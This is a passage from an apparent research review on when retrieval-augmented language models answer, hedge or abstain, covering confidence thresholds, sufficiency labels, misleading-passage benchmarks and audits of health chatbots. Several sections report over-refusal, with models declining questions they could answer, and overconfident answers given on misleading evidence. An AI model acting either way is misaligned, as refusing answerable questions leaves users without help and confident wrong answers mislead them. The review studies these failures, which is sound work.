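Larger models do somewhat better. By Moon's account, the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had abstained on every question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters gave too much weight to its own confidence. One extra point of confidence offset about 1.5 points of the stated threshold. This is a problem because reading something false can raise a model's confidence.

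Developers can instead train the penalty into the model. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) rewarded models with +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a fixed penalty for an error, and larger penalties produced more cautious models. Training a separate model for each penalty worked better than training one model to adjust to a stated penalty, so an operator who handles both trivia and medical questions might need two models.

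The other option is to keep the threshold outside the model. Moon had each model estimate the chance that its answer was true, corrected the estimates using questions with known answers, and let software apply the threshold. The system then answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should, from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The correction did not always work on new material. When it was fitted on TriviaQA, the system answered 29% of PopQA questions at the 75% threshold and did worse than if it had abstained on all of them.

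Song, Ward and colleagues (2026) applied Chow's rule in this way to agents that answer questions by querying a database of intensive-care records (*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*). Two small classifiers use the agent's queries and the results, one to estimate whether the question can be answered from the database and the other to estimate whether the agent's answer is right. At *c* = 1, the threshold lowered GPT-4o's coverage from 84% to 55% and raised the accuracy of its answers from 54% to 69%.

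At *c* = 9, the agent scored −3.02 points per question without the threshold and +0.03 with it, the same as refusing every question. Refusing earns slightly more than 0 because the test rewards it when the database lacks the answer. A system that answers almost no questions is of little use to a clinician, but at those stakes almost none of the agent's answers were worth giving.

### Sufficient context

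In a RAG system, the retrieved text provides evidence about *p*. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if a plausible answer to the question exists given the information in the text. An answer is plausible if it could answer the question, so a question about a birthplace needs a location. The text "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

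Joren and colleagues' label can apply even when the answer in the text is wrong. A working system has no answer key, so they wanted a label that software could assign from the question and the text alone. Given one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro assigned it correctly in 93% of 115 hand-labelled cases.

Text that contradicts itself generally counts as insufficient. If a system has only the ice blog, adding a page that warns against ice could therefore change the label from sufficient to insufficient, even though the system is now better informed. Sufficiency measures whether the text settles the question, so the system still needs a reliability score to judge whether that answer is correct.

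Models often answer when the context is insufficient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and on 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of these extra answers were right, since the models still answered between 35% and 62% of questions correctly with insufficient context, from memory, by inference or by luck. If models abstained whenever the context was insufficient, those correct answers would be lost.

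Joren and colleagues therefore combined two signals. The first is the model's own estimate that its answer is right. The second is the sufficiency label, which a smaller model assigns as 1 or 0. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, learns from past answers how much weight each deserves:

*P*(right) = σ(*b*₀ + *b*₁ · confidence + *b*₂ · sufficiency)

The system abstains when the result falls below a cut-off, which the operator can set high for medicine and low for creative writing. Among the questions the system answered, the share it got right was 2 to 10% higher than with confidence alone. The gain was largest with Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA. With the same model on Musique, a harder set of multi-step questions, the sufficiency label got a weight of 0 and there was no gain.

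The small labelling model cannot read long inputs, so the researchers split the text into chunks and labelled the whole text sufficient if any one chunk was. This hides contradictions between chunks, and a single misleading passage is enough to get the whole text labelled sufficient. A reliability score could be added to the same formula as a third input with its own weight. Learning that weight would require past answers based on both good and bad sources, because a score that never varies can't predict anything.

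### Later ways to estimate the chance

The models in that 2024 study are now old, and later work has moved on to systems that search several times before answering. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, estimate confidence by disturbing the search. Their method picks a random step in the model's reasoning and does one of three things:

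- It rewords the search query.
- It tells the model to treat what it has found so far as unhelpful and to search again.
- It asks the model to check its final answer.

The model then continues from that point, and the confidence is the share of these runs that reach the original answer. The reruns find about 25 different documents per question, compared with 16 for ordinary repeated sampling. The method ranked right answers above wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.82, and it improved decisions about when to abstain by about 5%.

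New searches may find a source that contradicts the original passage, which rereading that passage cannot do. They don't help if every search returns copies of the same false article.

Some systems decide whether to answer before the model writes anything. *The Energy to Say No* describes such a check for a system that answers women's health questions from medical guidelines. The researchers embedded questions derived from the guidelines and trained a model to assign an "energy" to every point in the embedding space. The energy is low for questions like those the guidelines cover and high for unfamiliar ones. If it is too high, the system abstains.

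On the hardest of three test sets, the check had an AUROC of 0.946 for telling covered questions from others, compared with 0.895 for a check based on ordinary classifier probabilities. But when the cut-off was set to classify 95% of one kind of question correctly, the check still misclassified 41.3% of the other kind, compared with 69.4% for the probability-based check.

This check does not use a source's record. It suits an operator who has already dealt with reliability by admitting only guidelines, so the main remaining risk is a question the guidelines don't cover. If someone added the ice blog to the collection, questions about ice and burns would start to appear covered.

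### Training for four cases

Another approach is to train the answering model to recognise when it should abstain. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, sort training questions by whether the model's memory and the retrieved passages contain the right answer. To test memory, they ask the model the question several times without documents and count how often it is right. To test the passages, GPT-4o judges whether they state or imply the known answer. Each of the four cases has a preferred response and some rejected ones:

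| Memory has the answer | Passages have it | Preferred response | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The right answer | "I don't know" |
| Yes | No | The right answer, from memory | Wrong answers taken from the passages; "I don't know" |
| No | Yes | The right answer, from the passages | Wrong answers, with or without the passages; "I don't know" |
| No | No | "I don't know" | Invented answers, and even the right answer |

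In the last case, even the right answer is rejected because a model with no basis for an answer could only have reached it by luck, and rewarding lucky guesses would teach the model to guess.

Training then makes the preferred responses more probable and the rejected ones less so. Some examples count for more than others. One added component reads the question with the passages and another reads the question alone, and each divides a total of 1 among "supported", "unsupported" and "uncertain". The conflict between them is

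κ = *m*(supported) · *r*(unsupported) + *m*(unsupported) · *r*(supported)

where *m* comes from the question alone and *r* from the version with passages. If *m* is 0.6 supported and 0.2 unsupported, and *r* is 0.1 supported and 0.8 unsupported, κ is 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50. The example's weight in training is 1 + γ · κ · (1 − *r*(uncertain)). With γ set to 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, that gives 1.45, so this example counts almost half as much again as one without conflict.

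Shin and colleagues define "supported" as the two cases in which the passages contain the answer, and "unsupported" as the two in which they don't. Both components therefore estimate whether the passages contain the answer, and one does so without access to them. This differs from Shin and colleagues' description of κ as a clash between memory and retrieved evidence.

On three sets of general-knowledge questions, the trained Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 76% of the questions that neither its memory nor the passages could answer. Divide-Then-Align, an earlier method with the same four cases, abstained on 60%. The share of answers that were right rose from 54% to 68%. With Qwen3 8B, the new method's answers were also more accurate, but it abstained on 41% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 48% for the earlier method.

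About half of the Llama model's abstentions were unnecessary, because the answer was in the model's memory or the retrieved passages. An accuracy of 68% is good enough only when the stakes are low. At *c* = 9, the model would lose an average of 2.2 points per answer. The training also fixes a single level of caution, so an operator has no cut-off to raise for medical questions.

Training on the four cases can't replace a reliability score either. The researchers had the answers, so they knew which passages were wrong, but the finished model has to judge that from the text. Their passages came from Wikipedia, where a failed search mostly returns text that doesn't contain the answer. A fluent page that argues for the wrong answer gives the model far fewer signs that the page is wrong.

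### Putting the chance into words

If the rule calls for a hedge, the system has to choose how strongly to word it. "Possibly" and "almost certainly" suggest very different chances, and models often use a phrase that doesn't match their accuracy. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for correcting the wording after the model has answered. Despite its name, the method retrieves phrases, not documents.

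First, it estimates the model's confidence, for example from agreement among 20 answers to the same question. It then corrects that figure with a formula fitted to questions with known answers:

corrected confidence = σ(*w* · logit(confidence) + *b*)

Here logit is the logarithm of the odds, and σ turns the result back into a probability. If fitting gave *w* = 0.5 and *b* = −0.8, a confidence of 90% would become 57%. The method then looks up five phrases that convey about the adjusted confidence, and a language model uses them to rewrite the answer.

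To build the list of phrases, Yeh and colleagues collected hedges from three commercial models and had another model put each one into statements that nobody could verify. Three small models then rated how confident each statement sounded. The list includes the spread of each phrase's ratings as well as the average, because readers disagree about what a phrase means.

Across five open models and three question sets, the method reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59% when it used agreement among answers to measure confidence. It also did better than asking the model to hedge and than giving the rewriting model the corrected confidence without the list of phrases.

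The same three small models served as the "readers" who judged the rewritten answers. The researchers compared the models' ratings with human ones, but did not test whether people made better decisions with the new wording. They also note that the method is only as good as the confidence it starts from. If 20 answers all repeat the ice blog, the rewritten advice may sound confident. Since the list accepts any probability, a system could look up one that accounts for the source's reliability.

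### How readers respond

Hedges are less useful when readers disagree about what they mean. Suppose acting on a wrong answer would do a reader four times as much harm as acting on a right one would do good, so that acting makes sense only if the answer is more than 80% likely to be right. A reader who takes "probably" to mean 85% will act, and one who takes it to mean 60% won't. A number would avoid the ambiguity, but Yeh and colleagues cite research showing that people find numerical probabilities hard to reason with.

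Stating the reason for doubt may work better than using a vague adverb. Readers who learn that a piece of advice comes from a personal blog can apply what they already know about blogs. A list of confidence phrases can't supply the reason, because that information comes from the source.

Systems usually leave such information to the citations, which readers seldom look at. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each participant saw answers with zero, one or five citations. For some, the links fitted the answer, and for others the researchers took links at random from other people's questions.

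Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five was not significant. ChatGPT wrote the answers in every condition. The researchers found the links afterwards by searching Google for the finished answer, so the citations did not influence what the answers said.

Even random links unrelated to the answer raised trust, by about 0.13 points. In the study's regression, having citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but the effect was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random.

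Participants checked the links on only 193 of 1,976 answers with citations, just under 10%. Checking a link meant holding the mouse over it, which showed the web address but not the page. Those who checked gave lower ratings. That may be because sceptical people check more, and the study can't separate this from any effect of what they saw. Participants who checked a random link didn't trust the chatbot less on later questions.

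An increase of 0.4 on a ten-point scale is small, and a trust rating doesn't measure whether readers act on advice. Still, the added trust counteracts the hedge. If a citation makes readers more willing to act on a wrong answer, the penalty for a hedged error rises above the assumed 0.3*c*, and at 0.6*c* hedging would no longer be the best choice at any level of confidence. A system that cites the ice blog should therefore say in the answer that the page is a personal blog.

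## Tests of abstention when evidence is missing or misleading

An operator without reliability scores can still instruct the model in the prompt to abstain if the passages do not contain enough information. This rule suits a search that finds nothing useful. If someone asks about a burn and the retriever returns five pages on frostbite, the model can decline because they contain no answer. But if one of the five is the ice blog, the passages do contain an answer (in Joren and colleagues' terms, the context is sufficient), so under the rule the model should give it.

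A model can detect missing evidence just by reading the retrieved text. To detect misleading evidence, the model or the system must compare the passage with something outside it, such as the model's memory, a second independent page or the source's record. This is because a fluent passage recommending ice for a burn reads much like one recommending cool water.

### The same questions with four kinds of passages

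Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, separates the two problems with a benchmark called GRAB-RAG, which keeps the questions fixed and changes the passages. It has 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA. The model always gets five passages, in one of four versions:

| Version | Passages | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Five with the right answer | Answer |
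| Degraded | Three with the right answer, two on the subject without it | Answer |
| Missing | Five on the subject without the answer | Abstain |
| Misleading | One that supports a wrong answer, four without the answer | Abstain |

Each question has only one or two genuine passages with the answer, so the supportive and degraded versions repeat them.

Software made each misleading passage by replacing the right answer in a genuine passage with something of the same kind. For the question of who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", it changed Tami Lynn to Anne Archer and left the other details alone. The comparison between missing and misleading passages uses only the 202 questions from Natural Questions and 330 from HotpotQA for which the software found a clean replacement.

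Setiawan tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters (Phi-4-mini, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) under five policies. Three of the policies are prompts. The simplest is an instruction to answer only from the passages, the second adds explicit permission to abstain, and the third also requires step-by-step reasoning about whether the passages are sufficient. The other two policies check the answer against the model's memory. The table gives averages over the three models and two question sets.

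| Policy | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with supportive passages | Right answers lost, supportive | Right answers lost, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Permission to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% by definition | 8.7% |
| Permission and step-by-step reasoning | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% | 11.5% |
| Answer comparison | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
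| Contradiction check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% | 51.4% |

The last two columns show how many questions a model declined under each policy, out of those it had answered correctly from supportive passages when it was allowed to abstain.

When the evidence was missing, models with permission to abstain answered at most 1% of questions in any combination of model and question set (the paper's text gives a looser limit of 3%). Replacing one of the five passages with a misleading one raised the average answer rate to 41.6%, with a range from 13.6% for Phi on HotpotQA to 74.3% for Llama on Natural Questions. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error, 3% were right and the rest were wrong in some other way.

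Permission to abstain also reduced coverage when the passages were good. It turned 378 answers into abstentions, and slightly under half of those answers had been right. Step-by-step reasoning helped little. According to Setiawan, all three prompts lead the model to consider whether the passages contain enough information to answer. A misleading passage does contain enough, so reasoning more carefully about that question still leads to the wrong answer.

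The models did better on HotpotQA, where they answered about 20% of the misleading questions, compared with 63% on Natural Questions. Setiawan suggests that a changed name often breaks the chain of facts in a multi-step question, so the model can detect an inconsistency even if it lacks the correct fact. A few edits were also absurd, such as one that made a brewery the opponent of the Republic of Indonesia, and 13% of a sample of 200 made no sense. Models answered about one percentage point more often on the sensible ones, so the nonsensical edits did not create the effect.

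### Checking the answer against memory

Both checks ask the model each question twice, once with the passages and once without. If the model abstains with the passages, so does the system. If it has no answer from memory, or gives that answer a confidence below 50%, the system keeps the answer from the passages. When both attempts produce a confident answer, the policies differ:

- The answer comparison abstains unless the two answers have nearly the same words.
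- The contradiction check takes the statement "The answer to this question is …", filled in with the answer from memory, and has a separate language-inference model compare it with every passage. If any passage contradicts the statement, the system abstains.

Each check reduced the number of answers to misleading questions by about two-thirds. But the answer comparison also reduced the number of answers to supportive questions by 58%, so it mostly made the models answer less often overall. The contradiction check was more selective. It reduced answers to supportive questions by 31%, or by 48% when the passages were degraded.

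Inaccurate recall explains most of these losses. Without passages, the models correctly answered only 12% of the questions that had a misleading version, but their average confidence when they answered was 91%. The 50% cut-off therefore filtered out almost nothing, and the models kept wrong answers from memory even when the passages were right. On HotpotQA, by contrast, Phi had no answer from memory for 95% of the questions, so the checks had nothing to compare and barely changed its behaviour.

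Setiawan confirmed this with Llama on Natural Questions by giving the contradiction check the correct answer instead of the one from memory. Its losses with supportive passages fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, and it still let through only 6.9% of the misleading questions. The result shows that the check can work if the answer it uses for comparison is correct, though no working system has that answer. Losses with degraded passages stayed at 58.3%, perhaps because the language-inference model mistook passages without an answer for contradictions.

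Both checks fail when memory and the passage share the same error, because the two answers match and the passage doesn't contradict the false memory. Under the contradiction check, Llama still answered about 15 of the misleading Natural Questions, all wrongly, and Setiawan attributes this to shared errors. GRAB-RAG probably understates how common shared errors are. Its software picked the wrong answers from a pool of names, so a model would seldom have learned the same mistakes in training. Shared errors are more likely with popular myths, because a model trained on many pages recommending ice may confirm what the ice blog says.

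Whether such a check is worthwhile depends on how often misleading passages turn up. If the model can answer every question correctly from good passages, the contradiction check prevents about 28 wrong answers per 100 questions with misleading passages and loses 31 right answers per 100 questions with good ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the check helps overall only when more than half of all questions have a misleading passage. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, the threshold falls to 11%. Setiawan cites a 2025 study that found conflicting information in roughly a quarter of the contexts retrieved from the web. Conflict is a different problem from a lone false passage, but the finding suggests that false passages are not rare.

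GRAB-RAG gives the models no reliability scores, so they can rely only on the passages and their own memory. A useful score would have to supply evidence independent of both. Publisher ratings could not do so here, because the genuine and edited passages all come from Wikipedia.

### Refusing questions the model could answer

Irrelevant passages can also make a model refuse questions it can answer from memory. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, identified such questions for each model by asking every question many times without documents. Qwen 2.5 7B refused none of these questions when given no passages, 35.5% when given ten irrelevant passages, and none when given one good passage and nine irrelevant ones.

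Whether such a refusal is a mistake depends on what the operator wants. Zhou and colleagues call it over-refusal because the model had the answer. GRAB-RAG would count the same refusal as correct because its prompts allow answers only from the passages. ERA, the training method of Shin and colleagues, also favors answering from memory. That answer may well be right, but it has no source for a reader to check or a system to score.

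Training a model to refuse can make over-refusal worse. R-tuning trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it gets wrong without documents. When all ten passages were irrelevant, an R-tuned Qwen refused 67.8% of the questions it should have answered. Zhou and colleagues cut this to 27.0% by including irrelevant passages in the training examples. The share of correct responses, counting both right answers and proper refusals, rose from 29.0% to 62.0%. But the model also became less likely to use good evidence. With one good passage among the ten, its correct responses fell from 86.3% to 78.7%.

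They also tried having software make the decision by comparing the model's uncertainty with and without the passages. If the model seems able to answer from memory, the system ignores the passages. It may abstain only when neither memory nor the passages seem to help. With ten irrelevant passages, the untrained model's over-refusal was 28.2% under this method and 77.0% under a simple uncertainty cut-off.

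*LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) avoids the dispute about memory by asking about invented companies, products and people, so the answers can be found only in the passages. It has 54 answerable questions, written in Japanese and translated into English. A model over-abstains if it declines one of these. Another 60 questions in each language call for abstention, nearly all because the evidence is missing. The table shows six of the 15 models, with both languages combined.

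| Model | Abstained correctly | Over-abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.8% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 90.8% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.2% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.7% | 21.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the most reliable at abstaining, but it also over-abstained the most, declining questions it could have answered. The two did not always go together. GPT-5 came within about four points of Claude on correct abstention with a quarter of the over-abstentions, and Llama 3.1 8B did badly on both measures. Claude's over-abstention rate was 14.8% in Japanese and 37.0% in English. All these rates are rough because one question changes a rate by almost two points in each language.

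Some over-abstention comes from how operators prepare documents. When long tables were split into pieces and shuffled, many models abstained even though all the figures were there. Itai and colleagues therefore recommend putting the pieces back in order before the model reads them. Their benchmark barely tests misleading evidence, since only three questions per language have passages that contradict each other.

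### Searching for answers that do not exist

Some questions have no answer in any document, but a search may still return pages that seem to supply one. For *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), Xie, Gopinath and colleagues collected 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable ones ask about the future, some rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and others are too vague, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state.

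Xie and colleagues tested nine models with and without a search tool. On average, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. They report these changes as 24.0% and 12.8%, relative to the starting values. More than half of the fall in abstention came from Hermes 3 3B, a small model whose rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by an average of 3.7 points, so for most models search helped far more than it hurt on this test.

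When o4-mini could search up to 19 times per question, its accuracy levelled off after about seven searches, but its abstention on unanswerable questions kept getting worse.

The content of the search results mattered more than the number of searches. A language model sorted the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none, for example by stating that nobody knows. The table gives the range across six models.

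| Documents retrieved for an unanswerable question | Correct abstention |
|---|---|
| All seemed to support an answer | 16–20% |
| At least half seemed to support an answer | 36–57% |
| Most indicated that there was no answer | 72–84% |
| All indicated that there was no answer | 89–99% |

These groups depend on what the search happened to return. When a question brings up pages saying "nobody knows", a model might have recognised it as unanswerable without them, so the documents may not fully explain the abstention. To test their effect directly, Xie and colleagues wrote ten such documents for every question and added them to the database. Correct abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%. They suggest that the retriever seldom ranked the new documents highly, or that other documents outnumbered them, in which case the experiment tested the retriever more than the model.

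Documents of this kind are scarce on the web, where people mostly write about what they know. They made up 13% to 22% of the material retrieved for unanswerable questions. They can also mislead by presenting a settled question as open, as the CDC's current page on autism does. A model that relied on such a page would abstain or hedge when it should answer plainly.

Changing the prompt helped more than adding documents. Telling models that they could abstain raised correct abstention to 60.2%, and showing them examples raised it to 63.4%. Each change reduced accuracy on answerable questions by less than two points. As in GRAB-RAG, instructions take little effort and are useful when a question has no answer.

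### Whether larger models do better

GRAB-RAG tested only small models, and Setiawan leaves larger ones to future work. The search results suggest that size alone does not make models abstain reliably. None of the six models in the last table, which include Kimi K2, Qwen3 235B and o4-mini, abstained more than 20% of the time when every document seemed to support an answer. That condition is close to GRAB-RAG's misleading condition, except that here no right answer existed.

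*Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 on FaithEval, a benchmark with unanswerable and misleading contexts. On questions where it should always have abstained, GPT-5.1 abstained 5.1% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 38.7% with one that encouraged abstention. The main results do not separate missing from misleading evidence, so they do not show which causes more of the errors.

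Their own method raised GPT-5.1's abstention to 70.1% by testing whether an answer comes from the passages. Software replaces the names in the question and passages with invented ones, asks the model again and restores the original names in the new answer. It does this three times, and the system abstains unless at least two of the three new answers match the original answer. If a model had named a company's chief executive from memory, the invented company name would remove the cue it relied on, and the new answers would no longer match.

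A clear but false passage should pass this test. In the edited passage about the singer, the software might change Anne Archer to Elian Voss. The model would faithfully follow the passage and answer "Elian Voss", which the software would change back to Anne Archer. All three answers would match, and the system would give the wrong name.

None of these tests included a model released in 2026, so they do not show how large the gap is for the strongest current systems. Those systems have learned more facts in training, which should help them recognise false claims about familiar subjects. Some also make good use of information about sources, as GPT-6 Sol did when a prompt gave it each source's record. Neither advantage helps when the only evidence is one passage about something new, from a source with no record. To catch an error there, even a very capable model would have to look for further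 evidence.

### What trained remedies cover

Two methods from September 2026 train small models to respond differently to good and bad passages. In *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that models answer without support because every example in ordinary training has an answer. A model that would guess when evidence is missing therefore scores as well in training as one that would abstain.

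They therefore show the model each question in three versions. It learns to give the right answer when it has the supporting passages, to give the same answer when a distractor (a related passage without the support) appears beside them, and to reply "Insufficient information" when only the distractor remains. Training minimises

loss = −log *P*(answer | support) − log *P*(answer | support + distractor) − 0.5 · log *P*(abstention | distractor)

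With only the first two terms, Qwen3 8B answered 66.1% of the supported questions correctly and answered every question that lacked support. Adding the third term left its accuracy at 66.1% and cut unsupported answers to zero. This comparison slightly overstates the method's benefit because the model trained with two terms had learned never to abstain. A prompt that allowed abstention reduced unsupported answers to 33% on average without any training, but it had little effect on TriviaQA, where the model could often recall an answer.

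Distractors need to be closely related to the question. When Li and colleagues took distractors from other questions, the model still answered 67% of the unsupported questions, so it had apparently learned to refuse mainly when the text was off topic.

The training also did not generalise to other gaps in the evidence. The model answered 83% of questions when it had only one of the necessary passages, and 99% when negation made the evidence insufficient. The successful tests used passages that a search had returned in place of the right ones, so they do not show that the model can recognise a fluent passage with a false answer. The method also teaches the model to abstain when it could answer from memory, which Zhou and colleagues would count as over-refusal.

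*Sieve and Sage* (Won, An and Lee, 2026) deals with false passages more directly. A small classifier reads the question and all the retrieved passages, then estimates the probability that the passages contain distracting material, such as a contradiction. If the probability is 50% or more, the system abstains without calling the language model. Otherwise, a version of Llama 3 8B trained for the task either answers the question or abstains for lack of evidence.

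On 491 medical test cases, the system gave 140 wrong answers, while a model trained with Divide-Then-Align gave 319. The system answered somewhat fewer of the answerable questions (86.2% vs. 91.4%), and its answers to them were right less often (46.0% vs. 50.9%). The reduction in wrong answers therefore came mostly from declining questions with bad evidence. An accuracy of 46% would still be far too low for medical advice.

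A system that can identify why it abstained can try to recover an answer. When the classifier detects a conflict, software removes each of the five passages in turn and rechecks the other four. On 113 questions flagged by the classifier in one test set, this raised accuracy from 24.7% to 86.7%. The result is surprisingly good because removing either side of a conflict ends it, and a check for contradictions alone cannot show which side is false. One possible explanation is that the classifier learned to recognise the style of the false passages, which the researchers generated with a language model. Passages written by people would be a harder test, and a reliability score could help decide which passage to remove.

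Won and colleagues train the classifier to distinguish "distracted" sets, which contain at least one correct passage and at least one misleading passage, from sets with correct evidence and no conflict. A set whose only answer is false, as in GRAB-RAG's misleading condition, has no such conflict to detect and fits none of their categories.

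## Source quality and caution in answers to health questions

Health chatbots already answer the public's questions, and researchers have begun to check the answers. Some studies rate the sources, some count how often a chatbot declines or hedges, and some judge whether the answers are right. A good result on one of these measures doesn't imply a good result on the others.

### Links to private clinics

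Clinics that sell unproven stem cell treatments publish pages that closely match what patients ask. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots* (2026) describes how often chatbots cite such businesses. In the study, published in the BMJ journal *Connections Digital Health & AI*, health scientist Jeremy Snyder and colleagues asked six chatbots about stem cells for Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, with questions such as "Are stem cells good for autism?" They tested the questions in London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto. Their 540 queries produced 5,025 links, about nine per answer.

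| Chatbot | Share of links to for-profit medical providers |
|---|---|
| Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

Overall, 23.4% of the links led to businesses selling treatments, about six times the share that led to government and other public institutions (3.7%). Research institutions accounted for 49.1%, news media for 11.9% and community organisations for 9.7%. Claude and Grok answered such questions with few links to clinics, although their remaining sources were not necessarily good.

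The study measured source quality, not accuracy or caution. A chatbot could link to a clinic and still correctly tell the user that the treatment is unproven. But participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment seldom checked the citations, so few users are likely to notice who runs a linked site.

About 17% of the for-profit links, or roughly 200, went to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that none of the questions mentioned. Snyder and colleagues believe these clinics wrote about stem cells only to appear in related searches. A source-type prior would help only if it had a category for sellers, and the priors Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon chose for health questions don't include one. A clinic that names its doctors, gives its address and cites journals could also score well on several of SourceBench's criteria.

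The problem dates back to at least 2024, when *Google AI overviews on stem cells are a bust so far*, a post on the stem cell blog The Niche, complained that Google's AI summaries drew on unproven clinics more often than not. It blamed the underlying search, which often ranked clinics as high as or higher than universities and the US National Institutes of Health.

### Two refusals in 250 answers

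Houston (June 2026) reported in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* that a fifth of answers from five chatbots were "highly problematic". The figure comes from a study by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues, who collected the answers in February 2025 and published the study in *BMJ Open* in April 2026.

BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok ten questions each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay user to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if the user followed it without professional guidance. They rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer.

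The chatbots showed almost no caution. Only Meta AI refused anything, declining one question about anabolic steroids and one about alternative cancer treatments. The other 248 answers, 99% of the total, sounded confident and had few caveats. Half the answers were problematic, so refusing every question would have been better if a problematic answer does more harm than a sound one does good.

The references were also poor, averaging 40% complete, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list. Some of the cited papers did not exist. This is a different fault from citing a clinic, and a reliability score for retrieved documents cannot help with it. Tiller and colleagues describe chatbots as answering from their training data by default, so the study is mainly evidence about model memory.

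The headline figure probably overstates the risk in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote prompts to push the models towards misinformation. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the results. Open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers.

The models were also old. PsyPost lists them as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from 2022. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* tested ChatGPT 3.5 on questions about weight-loss surgery and found no incorrect answers, so the choice of questions and marking scheme can matter as much as the model.

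Even reputable institutions can misreport such findings. George Washington University's *New Studies Raise Red Flags About Using AI Chatbots for Medical Advice*, a tip sheet for journalists, apparently refers to this study but gives the share of dangerous answers as roughly 20% of the *incorrect* ones. That would be about 10% of all answers, half the published rate. The page would still get full marks for domain authority on SourceBench because it has a .edu address.

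Newer chatbots have done better on a narrower test. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* (2026) put 11 questions about a wrist injury to each of four chatbots. Eight of the 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement: four from Copilot, four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. No answer met the study's standard for potentially harmful advice. But with only 11 answers each, a chatbot that makes an error in a fifth of its answers on average would still get a perfect score about one time in 12.

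References remain a weak point. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, a study of questions about a skin condition, found that the share of fabricated references ranged from 18% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10% to 58% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, so those answers avoided fabricated references but left readers with none to check.

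### Transplant centres that give different advice

Good sources can give conflicting answers to the same health question. Suppose someone who had a heart transplant three months ago asks when they can travel abroad again. The answer could be three, six or twelve months after surgery, depending on which hospital's handbook the system retrieves. *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer* (Li, Padman and Krishnan, 2026) uses this example to introduce an audit of how much an answer depends on its source. The audit did not measure whether the answers were accurate or cautious.

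They collected 102 patient handbooks from 23 US transplant centres, along with 1,115 questions from patient forums, charities and hospital websites. Qwen3 32B answered each question from one handbook at a time and had to reply "NOT ADDRESSED" if the handbook contained no answer. The same model then compared the answers in pairs:

| Relationship | Example | Share of compared pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Both centres tell patients to avoid grapefruit because it interacts with a transplant drug | 7.1% |
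| Complementary | One lists side effects, and the other also explains how to manage them | 75.4% |
| Divergent | One recommends exercise 6 weeks after the transplant, the other after 8 to 12 weeks | 12.9% |
| Contradictory | One allows living donors with an incompatible blood type, and the other rules them out | Under 0.1% |

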